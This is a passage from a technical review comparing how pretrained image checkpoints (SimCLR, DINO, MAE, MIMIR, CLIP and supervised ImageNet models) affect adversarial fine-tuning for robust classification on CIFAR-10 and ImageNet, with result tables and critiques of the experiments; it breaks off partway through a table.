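Part of the gain may instead come from how the final weights were chosen. Each fine-tuning run was set to last 100 epochs, and the researchers kept the weights with the best clean accuracy. Those weights apparently came from epoch 99 without pretraining and from epochs 45 to 60 with standard pretraining. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can fall even as the network fits its training images better, a problem called robust overfitting. It is more likely to affect weights from epoch 99 than weights from epoch 45. The selection rule also weakens the paper's claim that pretraining saves nearly half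 the epochs, because the epoch with the best clean accuracy may not be the first with acceptable robustness.

### A plain SimCLR checkpoint

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the only one of the four early papers that applied full adversarial fine-tuning to an ordinary SimCLR checkpoint. It pretrained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at β = 6, normally for 25 epochs.

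Their own method adds attacks to SimCLR's comparison of two views of a photograph. They tried attacking both views and attacking only one. In their preferred version, dual stream, the network trains on a clean pair and an attacked pair together. They also fine-tuned an adversarial Selfie checkpoint for comparison.

| Starting point (ResNet-18) | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90 | 49.36 |
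| SimCLR, standard | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| SimCLR, both views attacked | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| SimCLR, one view attacked | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| SimCLR, dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |
| Selfie, adversarial | 80.05 | 49.83 |

Standard SimCLR pretraining raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points, the latter close to the standard error. Jiang and colleagues expected the small robust gain because standard SimCLR doesn't train on adversarial images. Dual-stream pretraining raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, so adversarial pretraining made a clear difference here, unlike in the grid.

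The paper also includes a higher baseline for TRADES from random weights, 84.33% clean and 55.46% robust accuracy, but it comes from a much larger network, a Wide-ResNet-34-10. Dual-stream pretraining improved that network to 85.12% and 56.72%. The paper has no standard SimCLR run at this size. Comparing the ResNet-18 SimCLR result with this baseline would make SimCLR look harmful when the difference is due to the network.

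The experiments differ too much to rank SimCLR against Selfie, rotation and jigsaw, although its robust gain looks small beside their gains of more than three points. Adversarial Selfie pretraining, which both papers tested, improved robust accuracy over random weights by 3.8 points in the grid but only 0.5 points here. The papers used different networks, fine-tuning losses and rules for selecting weights. Jiang and colleagues kept the weights with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, which protects against robust overfitting. The gains from the other standard checkpoints might also have shrunk under the same procedure.

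A SimCLR checkpoint could still save training time. The dual-stream checkpoint reached 47.4% robust accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning, while the network that started from random weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. Jiang and colleagues don't plot accuracy by epoch for standard SimCLR, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on adversarial pretraining.

### A SimCLR model that only supplies labels

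*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvCL, which adds two more views of a photograph to SimCLR's two: an attacked copy and a copy that keeps only the fine detail. AdvCL uses a SimCLR model trained on ImageNet, but this does not test a standard contrastive checkpoint.

The ImageNet model only helps produce stand-in labels, and its weights are never the starting point for fine-tuning. It turns each unlabelled CIFAR-10 photograph into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm groups photographs with similar features. A separate ResNet-18 then trains adversarially, using the group numbers as labels.

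The choice of model used to produce the stand-in labels made little difference. Fan and colleagues compared several label sources by training an ordinary linear classifier on the frozen ResNet-18. With ten groups, robust accuracy was 50.1% when the features came from SimCLR on ImageNet, 50.1% from SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% from a supervised ImageNet model. Without the stand-in labels, it was 48.9%.

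After full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, AdvCL reached 83.6% clean accuracy, 52.8% under PGD and 49.8% under AutoAttack. Every checkpoint in that comparison was already robust, so it does not test standard contrastive pretraining. The five fully fine-tuned networks scored 3.0 to 3.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which shows how far PGD overstates robustness in this setting. The main results of the three earlier papers rely on PGD, so their robust accuracies are probably too high by a similar amount.

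### Contrastive and DINO checkpoints since 2024

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ten self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, MoCo v3 and DINO. They took public ResNet-18 checkpoints pretrained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and fine-tuned them on six datasets. Their method, Gen-AF, first trains adversarially, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the pretrained layers than for the new classifier. It then uses clean images to retrain the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness.

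The ranking depended on the pretraining data. With ImageNet checkpoints, average clean accuracy over the six datasets was 82.7% for DINO, 82.5% for MoCo v3 and 77.1% for SimCLR. With CIFAR-10 checkpoints, it was 90.5% for MoCo v3, 88.2% for SimCLR and 85.5% for DINO.

Their robust accuracies are not comparable with the PGD results above, because they were measured against attacks that are much easier to resist. The attacker built universal perturbations of up to 10/255 from the public checkpoint, without seeing the fine-tuned network. One MoCo v2 checkpoint, fine-tuned with TRADES, even scored higher on attacked pictures (at least 52.3%) than on clean ones (50.5%).

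Zhou and colleagues also tried the usual losses on STL-10, which also has ten classes. With classic adversarial training, the ImageNet SimCLR checkpoint reached 22.2% clean accuracy and the MoCo v2 checkpoint reached 13.7%, barely better than guessing. With TRADES, both reached about 50%. The learning rate is a likely cause of the failures. In the first stage of Gen-AF, raising the learning rate of the pretrained layers in a CIFAR-10 SimCLR checkpoint from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut clean accuracy from 77.8% to 24.5%. A contrastive checkpoint may therefore score poorly more because of the fine-tuning recipe than because of contrastive learning.

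In their one direct comparison with random weights, TRADES reached 67.4% clean accuracy on STL-10 from a checkpoint pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 66.7% from scratch. This 0.7-point gain was even smaller than SimCLR's in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, worked with larger networks. They adversarially fine-tuned base-size ViTs from DINO and DINOv2 for two epochs on ImageNet at 4/255, without labels. For each picture, the loss is

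$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2$$

where φ_orig(x) is the original checkpoint's list of features for the clean picture and φ(x + δ) is the new network's list for the attacked one. Minimising the loss keeps the features of attacked pictures close to the original features.

In the main test, models chose which of two pictures looks more like a third, and their choices were scored against human judgements. After fine-tuning, DINO's clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9%, and its accuracy under a 4/255 attack rose from 1.1% to 72.2%. A CLIP checkpoint with the same architecture rose from 85.1% to 90.6% on clean pictures and from 0.0% to 71.5% under attack. This reduced DINO's lead in clean accuracy from 5.1 points to 0.3. DINOv2's clean accuracy also rose after fine-tuning.

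In another test, closer to classification, Croce and colleagues labelled pictures as safe or unsafe by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. On unsafe pictures, the fine-tuned DINO had 84.4% clean accuracy and 67.1% under an 8/255 attack, while the fine-tuned CLIP had 94.8% and 74.4%. On safe pictures, CLIP was 5 points ahead without an attack, and the two were level under attack. The two checkpoints also differ in pretraining data, so the objective may not explain CLIP's advantage. The researchers did not train a classifier on the task in either test.

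Two defences for DINOv2 leave its weights unchanged. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable", trains extra input tokens on 1,600 ImageNet images. *Dithering Defense* (2026) alters the image before it reaches the network. No published study appears to adversarially fine-tune DINOv2 or DINOv3 as a classifier and then attack each image separately, although the forty-checkpoint benchmark does this for an original DINO ViT-B.

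### From ResNet-18 to current checkpoints

Every network in the grid was pretrained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so differences in pretraining data cannot explain the results. But this setup cannot measure the benefit of pretraining on images outside the downstream dataset, which accounts for much of the value of current checkpoints. In a check with a smaller network, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from their ImageNet pretraining, and robust accuracy fell by only about one point. A wide range of images seems to help even when few of them show the relevant objects, at least for robust checkpoints.

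Network size is another reason for caution, because pretraining helped the larger network less. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the dual-stream checkpoint raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.5 points on a ResNet-18, but by only 0.8 and 1.3 points on a Wide-ResNet-34-10. The Wide-ResNet started from random weights still beat their best pretrained ResNet-18 by 2.1 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 points in robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while the largest model in *DINOv3* (2025) has about 7 billion and reaches 88.4% on ImageNet-1k with only a linear classifier trained on top. It is unclear from the CIFAR-10 results how much of that accuracy would remain after adversarial fine-tuning.

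Tests on small images also leave much of what a current ViT does untested. A CIFAR-10 image has about a fiftieth as many pixel values as a 224×224 image, so an attacker has far fewer to change. At its original size, it holds only four 16×16 patches, and a masked autoencoder that hides 75% of them would have one patch to work from.

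## Supervised and masked-autoencoder starting points on full ImageNet

ImageNet-1k has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so pretraining has less to add. Many of the checkpoints that researchers fine-tune on ImageNet-1k were also pretrained on it, so adversarial fine-tuning shows the network no new images. If such a checkpoint still helps, the benefit must come from the state of its weights or from the additional training.

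Unless stated otherwise, the ImageNet results below use AutoAttack with an ε of 4/255 on the same 5,000 validation images as the RobustBench leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. For 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%.

### Supervised checkpoints against random weights

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, made an early case for pretrained ViTs, although mostly on small datasets. They adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 40 epochs. From random weights, it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images, so it was underfitting. Starting from supervised ImageNet checkpoints raised robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points on average, several times the gain that ResNets got from pretraining in the early CIFAR-10 experiments. ViTs probably gain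 more because they have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels are related, while convolutional networks are built to treat them that way.

On ImageNet-1k, Mo and colleagues fine-tuned only supervised checkpoints, for ten epochs. A ViT-B reached 62.3% clean and 28.8% robust accuracy. When they started training with a weaker attack and gradually strengthened it, the same checkpoint reached 69.1% clean and 34.6% robust accuracy. Changing the recipe can therefore raise robust accuracy by almost six points in a run this short.

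Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran the missing comparison with random weights. They trained three small networks, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, on ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs with a two-step APGD attack, using random crops as the only augmentation. The first two are small versions of the families already described. The third uses convolutions but works on 16-by-16 patches, like a ViT. They also tested each network with a convolutional stem, which uses a few small convolutional layers in place of the step that cuts the image into patches.

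| Network | Clean, random start | Clean, supervised start | Robust, random start | Robust, supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 | 69.4 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 64.2 | 69.1 | 37.6 | 42.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 | 68.0 | 31.7 | 38.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 62.1 | 69.5 | 33.5 | 41.8 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 | 66.8 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
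| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 62.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 44.3 |

Starting from supervised checkpoints instead of random weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points, and the ordinary ConvNeXt gained least. It also changed which architecture was more robust. Among the networks with a convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-T was 3.2 points more robust than ViT-S when both started from random weights, but 2.1 points less robust when both started from supervised checkpoints.

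The supervised checkpoints had seen only ImageNet-1k, so extra data cannot explain the gains, but extra training might. Fifty adversarial epochs with a two-step attack require 150 forward and backward passes per image. No public checkpoints existed for the networks with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues took the other layers from the version without one and gave the whole network another 100 epochs of ordinary training. The computation for those 100 epochs would have been enough for 33 more adversarial epochs from random weights, without counting the computation used to train the original checkpoint. The experiment shows that an already available checkpoint is worth using, but not that ordinary pretraining is a better use of computation than a longer adversarial run.

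### What longer training does to the advantage

A supervised checkpoint also made stronger data augmentation possible. Modern classifiers usually train on heavily distorted images and on blends of two images. When Singh and colleagues used this augmentation to train a ConvNeXt from random weights, training failed. With a supervised checkpoint, the augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, and extending training from 50 to 300 epochs raised it to 48.6%. ViT-S hardly benefited from the augmentation in 50 epochs but reached 44.0% after 300.

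None of the 300-epoch runs started from random weights, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts. The nearest evidence is a ViT-B that another group trained for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, apparently from random weights. Singh and colleagues list it at 76.6% clean and 53.5% robust accuracy. Their own ViT-B, which started from a supervised checkpoint, reached 73.3% and 50.0% in 50 epochs. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports 74.1% and 50.3% for a 300-epoch version of that model. The recipes differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a ViT-B evidently doesn't need a supervised start to do well in a long run.

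The supervised checkpoint is already an ImageNet-1k classifier, so its clean accuracy can serve as the baseline for the survival ratio. The three small networks with a convolutional stem had between 79.2% and 80.9% clean accuracy before adversarial training and between 70.2% and 72.7% after 300 epochs of it, so their survival ratios lie between 0.87 and 0.92.

### More labelled pretraining data

ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k, and checkpoints pretrained on it classify clean images more accurately. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared ConvNeXt checkpoints of three sizes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised clean accuracy on ImageNet-1k from 83.2% to 84.6% for the small version, from 83.8% to 85.8% for the base version and from 84.3% to 86.6% for the large one.

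Singh and colleagues found almost none of this advantage when they started from checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k. After 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-T had 46.7% robust accuracy from such a checkpoint and 46.5% from an ImageNet-1k checkpoint, while ViT-B had 49.6% and 50.0%. After 300 epochs, the figures for ConvNeXt-T were 48.3% and 48.6%. Clean accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points in each comparison.

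A lead of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 points seems to have shrunk to 0.6 or less after adversarial fine-tuning, though the comparison is inexact because the ordinary accuracies are known only for networks larger than ConvNeXt-T. Mo and colleagues also found no benefit from the larger dataset on CIFAR-10, where the ImageNet-21k checkpoint ended slightly behind.

### Masked autoencoders

Xu and colleagues compared random weights, a supervised checkpoint and an ordinary MAE checkpoint on full ImageNet. Their main subject is a new kind of adversarial pretraining, also called MIMIR, which adapts the masked autoencoder in three steps:

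- Hide 75% of the patches, as in an ordinary MAE.
- Perturb the visible patches with a one-step attack that makes the reconstruction worse.
- Train the network to reconstruct the original, unperturbed image.

The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{mse}}(x,\, x_{\mathrm{re}}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

where x is the clean image, x_re the reconstruction, and z the encoder's features for the perturbed image x + δ. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the perturbed image. Features that reveal less about it, but still allow the decoder to rebuild the clean picture, should have lost mostly the perturbation. The weight λ is tiny, at 0.00001.

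MIMIR produces robust checkpoints, so this section uses it only for comparison with the others. In the main comparison, Xu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a ViT-S on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs with a one-step PGD attack. They pretrained the MAE and MIMIR models themselves, for 800 epochs each, and downloaded the supervised checkpoint.

| Starting point (ViT-S) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
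| Random weights | 66.0 | 31.4 |
| Supervised | 67.0 | 33.7 |
| MAE | 70.0 | 35.6 |
| MIMIR | 71.0 | 37.2 |

Ordinary MAE pretraining beat random weights by 4.0 points in clean accuracy and 4.2 in robust accuracy. It beat the supervised checkpoint by 2.9 and 1.9 points. MIMIR improved robust accuracy over random weights by 5.8 points, so ordinary MAE achieved nearly three quarters of that gain without any attack during pretraining.

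Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the lead over the supervised checkpoint. Across three ImageNet runs of a ViT-S trained with MIMIR, Xu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.14 points for clean accuracy and 0.08 for accuracy under PGD. The lead also counts against choosing a checkpoint by its native robustness, since Huang and colleagues found lower native robustness in MAE than in the other four ViTs they tested. They used larger networks, though, so the native and fine-tuned results come from different checkpoints.

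The fine-tuning recipe may have favoured MAE. Xu and colleagues list a default setting that multiplies the learning rate by 0.65 for each layer further from the output, so the first layer of a twelve-layer network learns at less than 1% of the top rate. That suits a checkpoint whose early layers need little change. If they used the same setting when starting from random weights, the early layers would hardly have trained. The supervised checkpoint may also have needed different settings. It improved robust accuracy by only 2.3 points over random weights here, compared with 7.3 for the ViT-S in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Singh and colleagues trained for half as many epochs, which gave random weights less time to catch up, and used a stronger attack during training.

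The comparison also leaves out pretraining time. On four GPUs, Xu and colleagues spent about 60 hours pretraining a ViT-S with MAE for 800 epochs, and 46 hours on 300 epochs of fast, single-step adversarial training. The 60 hours of pretraining would be enough for about 390 more epochs of adversarial training from random weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether those extra epochs would close the four-point gap.

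### How much of MAE's clean accuracy survives

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned their MAE and MIMIR checkpoints on unmodified images, which gives the baseline for the survival ratio. The CIFAR-10 rows below use an ε of 8/255 and a ten-step attack during fine-tuning.

| Network and dataset | Pretraining | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, adversarial fine-tuning | Survival ratio | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
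| ViT-S, ImageNet-1k | MAE | 77.5 | 70.0 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet-1k | MIMIR | 78.7 | 71.0 | 0.90 | 37.2 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | MAE | 96.0 | 86.0 | 0.90 | 50.5 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | MIMIR | 96.0 | 88.1 | 0.92 | 53.2 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | MAE | 96.8 | 88.9 | 0.92 | 52.4 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | MIMIR | 96.9 | 89.3 | 0.92 | 54.6 |

On ImageNet, the two checkpoints keep the same share of their clean accuracy. MIMIR leads by about one point after both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning.

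The baseline for the supervised ViT-S has to come from another source. Public supervised checkpoints of this size reach about 80% on ImageNet, which would make the ratio about 0.84. On that estimate, the supervised network was about 2.5 points ahead of MAE before adversarial fine-tuning and 2.9 points behind afterwards. Part of this reversal may reflect the recipes, because the 80% comes from a longer recipe with heavier augmentation than the one behind MAE's 77.5%. A better ordinary recipe for MAE would raise its baseline and lower its ratio of 0.90.

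The CIFAR-10 results show that masked autoencoding can work on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Xu and colleagues used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so each image has 256 patches, of which 64 remain visible after masking. A ViT-S fine-tuned from an MAE checkpoint reached 86.0% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, compared with 75.4% and 26.2% for one trained from random weights for 300 epochs. Most of that gap is probably due to plain ViTs learning poorly from small images. The ViT-S trained from random weights reached only 32.8% under PGD, compared with 49.4% for the ResNet-18 that Jiang and colleagues also trained from random weights. The fine-tuning also used five million computer-generated images, so these scores are not comparable with earlier CIFAR-10 results.

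### What attacks during pretraining add to an MAE

Xu and colleagues also tested an adversarial MAE that perturbs the visible patches without the mutual-information term. They fine-tuned a ViT-T, an even smaller network, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. The ordinary MAE reached 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.3% under PGD. The adversarial MAE reached 74.7% and 46.3%, and MIMIR reached 76.3% and 47.6%.

These runs used MAE's default learning rate, which was too low for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Raising it twentyfold increased MIMIR's clean accuracy to 85.6%, a larger change than any difference between checkpoints. With a higher learning rate and 100 epochs, MIMIR outperformed ordinary MAE under AutoAttack by 2.7 points for ViT-S and 2.1 for ViT-B.

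On ImageNet, the adversarial MAE reached only 19.3% robust accuracy when fine-tuned with a one-step attack, because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack it is trained against and little else. Fine-tuning with a two-step attack fixed this and gave 70.0% clean and 36.9% robust accuracy. That robust accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the ordinary MAE's, but the ordinary MAE was fine-tuned with only a one-step attack. Moving from one step to two raised MIMIR's robust accuracy by 0.9 points, so the attacks during pretraining may have added as little as 0.3 points.

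### Stronger recipes and other architectures

In the ViT-S comparison, changing the attack used during fine-tuning mattered more than changing the checkpoint, except when MIMIR replaced random weights. When Xu and colleagues replaced two-step PGD with two-step APGD, the MIMIR checkpoint's robust accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.9%, but its clean accuracy fell by two points. Extending fine-tuning to 300 epochs brought robust accuracy to 46.1% and clean accuracy to 71.0%. They report no results for ordinary MAE or random starts with these stronger settings, so MAE's lead might be larger or smaller there.

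Comparing the results of Xu and colleagues with those of Singh and colleagues shows how MIMIR performs against supervised checkpoints in long fine-tuning runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Fine-tuning lasted 300 epochs, except in the supervised run of ViT-B with a convolutional stem, which lasted 250.

| Network | Supervised start | MIMIR start |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2 / 44.0 | 71.0 / 46.1 |
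| ViT-B | 74.1 / 50.3 | 76.3 / 54.3 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.6 / 48.1 | 72.7 / 48.4 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3 / 54.7 | 76.7 / 54.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.5 / 48.8 |

Starting from MIMIR pretraining raises a plain ViT's robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points. With a convolutional stem, or on a ConvNeXt, the difference is less than a point in either direction. Convolutions may already provide much of what a plain ViT gains from pretraining. Pretraining the stem with MIMIR as well raised ViT-B's robust accuracy to 55.1% but slightly lowered ViT-S's to 48.1%.

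MIMIR did better than ordinary MAE in every direct comparison, so an ordinary MAE would probably not beat a supervised checkpoint on these convolutional designs either. MAE's advantage may be limited to plain ViTs. Masked pretraining is also less convenient for a ConvNeXt, because its filters would slide across the masked areas. Xu and colleagues had to use sparse convolutions, which skip those areas but save less computation than dropping patches.

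### Two negative reports about SimMIM and CLIP

Xu and colleagues warn that pretraining does not always help. They write that models pretrained on ImageNet-21k with SimMIM, which like MAE hides patches and predicts their pixels, did about as well as models trained from scratch. They also write that CLIP pretraining made some configurations worse. Their introduction gives no figures for either claim. They cite Liu and colleagues for the CLIP result, and that study is probably the source of the SimMIM result too.

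That study uses three separate starting points, which are a supervised checkpoint trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, a SimMIM masked-image checkpoint, and CLIP's image encoder. Xu and colleagues seem to have merged the first two in their description. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k at 4/255 with a three-step PGD attack to see whether public checkpoints would shorten the training. They conclude overall that a checkpoint pretrained on a larger dataset is a better start than random weights and speeds up adversarial training, which is more favourable than the warning suggests.

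A weak result for SimMIM would not contradict MAE's good result on the ViT-S. Liu and colleagues chose SimMIM over MAE because it works with the Swin Transformer, a ViT variant that compares patches within local windows and merges them in stages. Like a ConvNeXt, a Swin has some built-in assumptions about image structure. MIMIR pretraining brought no clear benefit on a Swin-B either. With it, Xu and colleagues reached 55.9% robust accuracy after 150 epochs of fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues had reached 56.2% after 300.

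The clean accuracies in the same study also show how much a survival ratio depends on its baseline. The adversarially trained ViT-S has 70.2% clean accuracy, and an ordinary ViT-S trained only on ImageNet-1k has 74.4%, a ratio of 0.94. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raises the ordinary figure to 81.4%, which lowers the ratio for the same adversarially trained network to 0.86. With ImageNet-1k baselines, the ViT-S has a higher ratio than a ResNet-50 (0.87) or a ConvNeXt-B (0.92), but only because its ordinary training went poorly.

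### Scale and the ImageNet records

Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose quickly between 2022 and 2024. In October 2022, Mo and colleagues reported 38.6% for a Swin-B, just above the best entry they found on RobustBench. In 2023, Singh and colleagues reached 56.3% with a ConvNeXt-B, and 57.3% when they enlarged the test images to 256 by 256 pixels. Both groups started from supervised checkpoints. Liu and colleagues reached 59.6% with a Swin-L.

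*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 71.0% in January 2024. Its method, AdvXL, uses adversarial training from the outset instead of starting from a standard checkpoint of the image network. Training has a long first stage with images of 112 by 112 pixels and a one-step attack, followed by a short second stage with images of 224 by 224 pixels and a three-step attack.

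They tested each stage with a ViT-B on ImageNet-1k, measuring robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. After 200 epochs on small images, the network had 68.5% clean and 39.3% robust accuracy. Another 20 epochs on full-size images raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Using full-size images throughout gave 75.5% and 54.5%, but the first stage then took four times as much compute. The recipe follows earlier work that trained ViTs from scratch, so this is a second sign that a ViT-B can become fairly robust on ImageNet without a standard checkpoint if it is trained long enough.

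The record came from training a much larger network, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web images. These images have no class labels, so Wang and colleagues used a CLIP-style loss. The attack perturbs each image to weaken the match with its caption, and the image network learns to restore it. The text encoder, the only part that started from a standard checkpoint, came from an existing CLIP-style model and stayed frozen.

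The 71.0% result beat the previous best by 11.4 points, but it used a model five times larger and about a thousand times more data, and it doesn't separate the effects of model size and data. By contrast, ordinary training on ten times more images gave the ImageNet-21k checkpoints no measurable gain in robust accuracy. Extra images may help mainly when the network is trained on them under attack. Testing that would require training the same ViT-g on the same web images without attacks, then adversarially fine-tuning it on ImageNet.

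## CLIP against supervised ImageNet under six fine-tuning methods

In most of the ImageNet experiments, the network had already seen the same pictures during pretraining. People who download a checkpoint usually want to use it on a different and much smaller dataset. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* and got such poor results from standard checkpoints that they called a robust checkpoint necessary. Their study is the source of the common view that a standard checkpoint is a poor starting point whatever its pretraining objective. Later work has qualified that view, and Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, reversed the ranking of CLIP and supervised ViTs in robust accuracy by gradually increasing the perturbation during training.

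### Three starting points and six methods

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B and a Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. They used classic adversarial training with a seven-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, and tested with ten steps at the same ε. They started each network from either a supervised ImageNet-1k checkpoint or, for comparison, a robust checkpoint adversarially trained on ImageNet-1k at ε = 4/255. They also started the ViT-B from a CLIP checkpoint trained on LAION-2B, which has roughly 1,500 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, but there was no CLIP checkpoint for the Swin-B.

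The two datasets differ greatly in difficulty. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, while for Caltech256 the researchers used 57 for each of 257 classes. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech256.

Besides full fine-tuning and linear probing, they tried four methods that train the final layer and a small number of other weights:

- Adapter tuning adds a small trainable module to each layer and freezes the original weights.
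- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it, stored as the product of two much thinner matrices.
- Bias tuning updates only the constants that the layers add to their outputs.
- Visual prompt tuning feeds ten learned vectors into every layer alongside the image patches.

### CLIP's results

The supplement to the paper gives the results for the ViT-B. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD.

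| Method | ImageNet-1k start, CIFAR-10 | CLIP start, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k start, Caltech256 | CLIP start, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9 / 50.5 | 78.5 / 45.3 | 52.8 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 5.3 |
| Adapter | 64.2 / 29.1 | 58.7 / 28.5 | 46.2 / 10.9 | 8.0 / 6.6 |
| LoRA | 82.4 / 47.7 | 69.4 / 41.0 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Bias | 56.3 / 31.2 | 55.9 / 32.1 | 41.1 / 16.1 | 8.6 / 5.0 |
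| Visual prompts | 68.6 / 31.4 | 40.4 / 24.9 | 36.9 / 9.9 | 7.7 / 4.9 |
| Linear probing | 53.0 / 0.2 | 74.9 / 0.0 | 53.8 / 0.5 | 26.1 / 0.5 |

CLIP had lower robust accuracy than the supervised ImageNet checkpoint in nine of the twelve comparisons. It was ahead in the other three, but either by less than a point or in a comparison where both runs had failed. With full fine-tuning, CLIP's robust accuracy was 5.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 20.6 points lower on Caltech256. In their conference slides, Hua and colleagues summarise this as "Pretraining on a larger dataset does not help", but the two checkpoints also differ in pretraining objective.

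Several of the Caltech256 runs seem to have failed, so they provide little evidence of how robust CLIP's features could become. With LoRA, CLIP scored exactly 4.86% on both clean and attacked pictures, and its results with visual prompts and bias tuning are close to that figure. A network that gives every picture the same answer would get identical clean and attacked scores, because an attack cannot change an answer that doesn't depend on the picture. Random guessing among 257 classes would score only 0.4%, but the test set contains whatever remained after the researchers took 60 pictures from each class, so always naming one of the largest classes can score much higher.

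### What freezing the weights does

On Caltech256, visual prompt tuning on the Swin-B had the highest robust accuracy of any method that froze most of the weights of a standard checkpoint, at 18.4%. Full fine-tuning of the same network reached 34.8%. Linear probing did not exceed 1.6% on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on CLIP classified about three quarters of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

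The failure of linear probing is easy to explain. Let φ(x) be the frozen network's features for picture x. The final layer gives class k the score w_k · φ(x) + b_k, where the weights w_k and the constant b_k are all that training can change. An attack δ changes the correct class's lead over class k by

$$(w_y - w_k)\cdot\left(\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\right)$$

where y is the correct class. Suppose one feature is about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 3. Doubling its weight doubles the gap between cats and dogs but also doubles the damage from the attack, so the attacker still wins. The classifier needs features that separate the classes and hardly move under attack, and a standard checkpoint offers few of those at 8/255.

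Adapters, LoRA, bias tuning and visual prompts can change the features, so this explanation only partly applies to them. Hua and colleagues support it with pictures of the loss gradient, which shows the pixels that affect the loss most. The gradients follow the shapes of objects when the checkpoint is robust, but with a standard checkpoint they do so clearly only after full fine-tuning. The pictures fit the explanation, but training that went badly for some other reason could equally have produced them.

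The LoRA results suggest another reason. Starting from the supervised ViT-B, LoRA came within 2.8 points of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, far ahead of adapters, which have more trainable weights. On Caltech256, it scored about 1% even on clean images, although a linear probe on the same frozen checkpoint scored 53.8%. LoRA could have matched the linear probe by leaving its corrections at zero, so the failure looks like an optimisation problem rather than a limit of the frozen features.

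Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got much better results with frozen weights in *FullLoRA*. They adversarially fine-tuned a supervised ImageNet-1k ViT-B on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs at 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. Their method, FullLoRA, applies LoRA to more of the network and rescales the features with a trainable normalisation step before each correction.

| What training updates (ViT-B, CIFAR-10) | Trainable weights, millions | Clean | AutoAttack |
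|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 85.15 | 82.8 | 48.3 |
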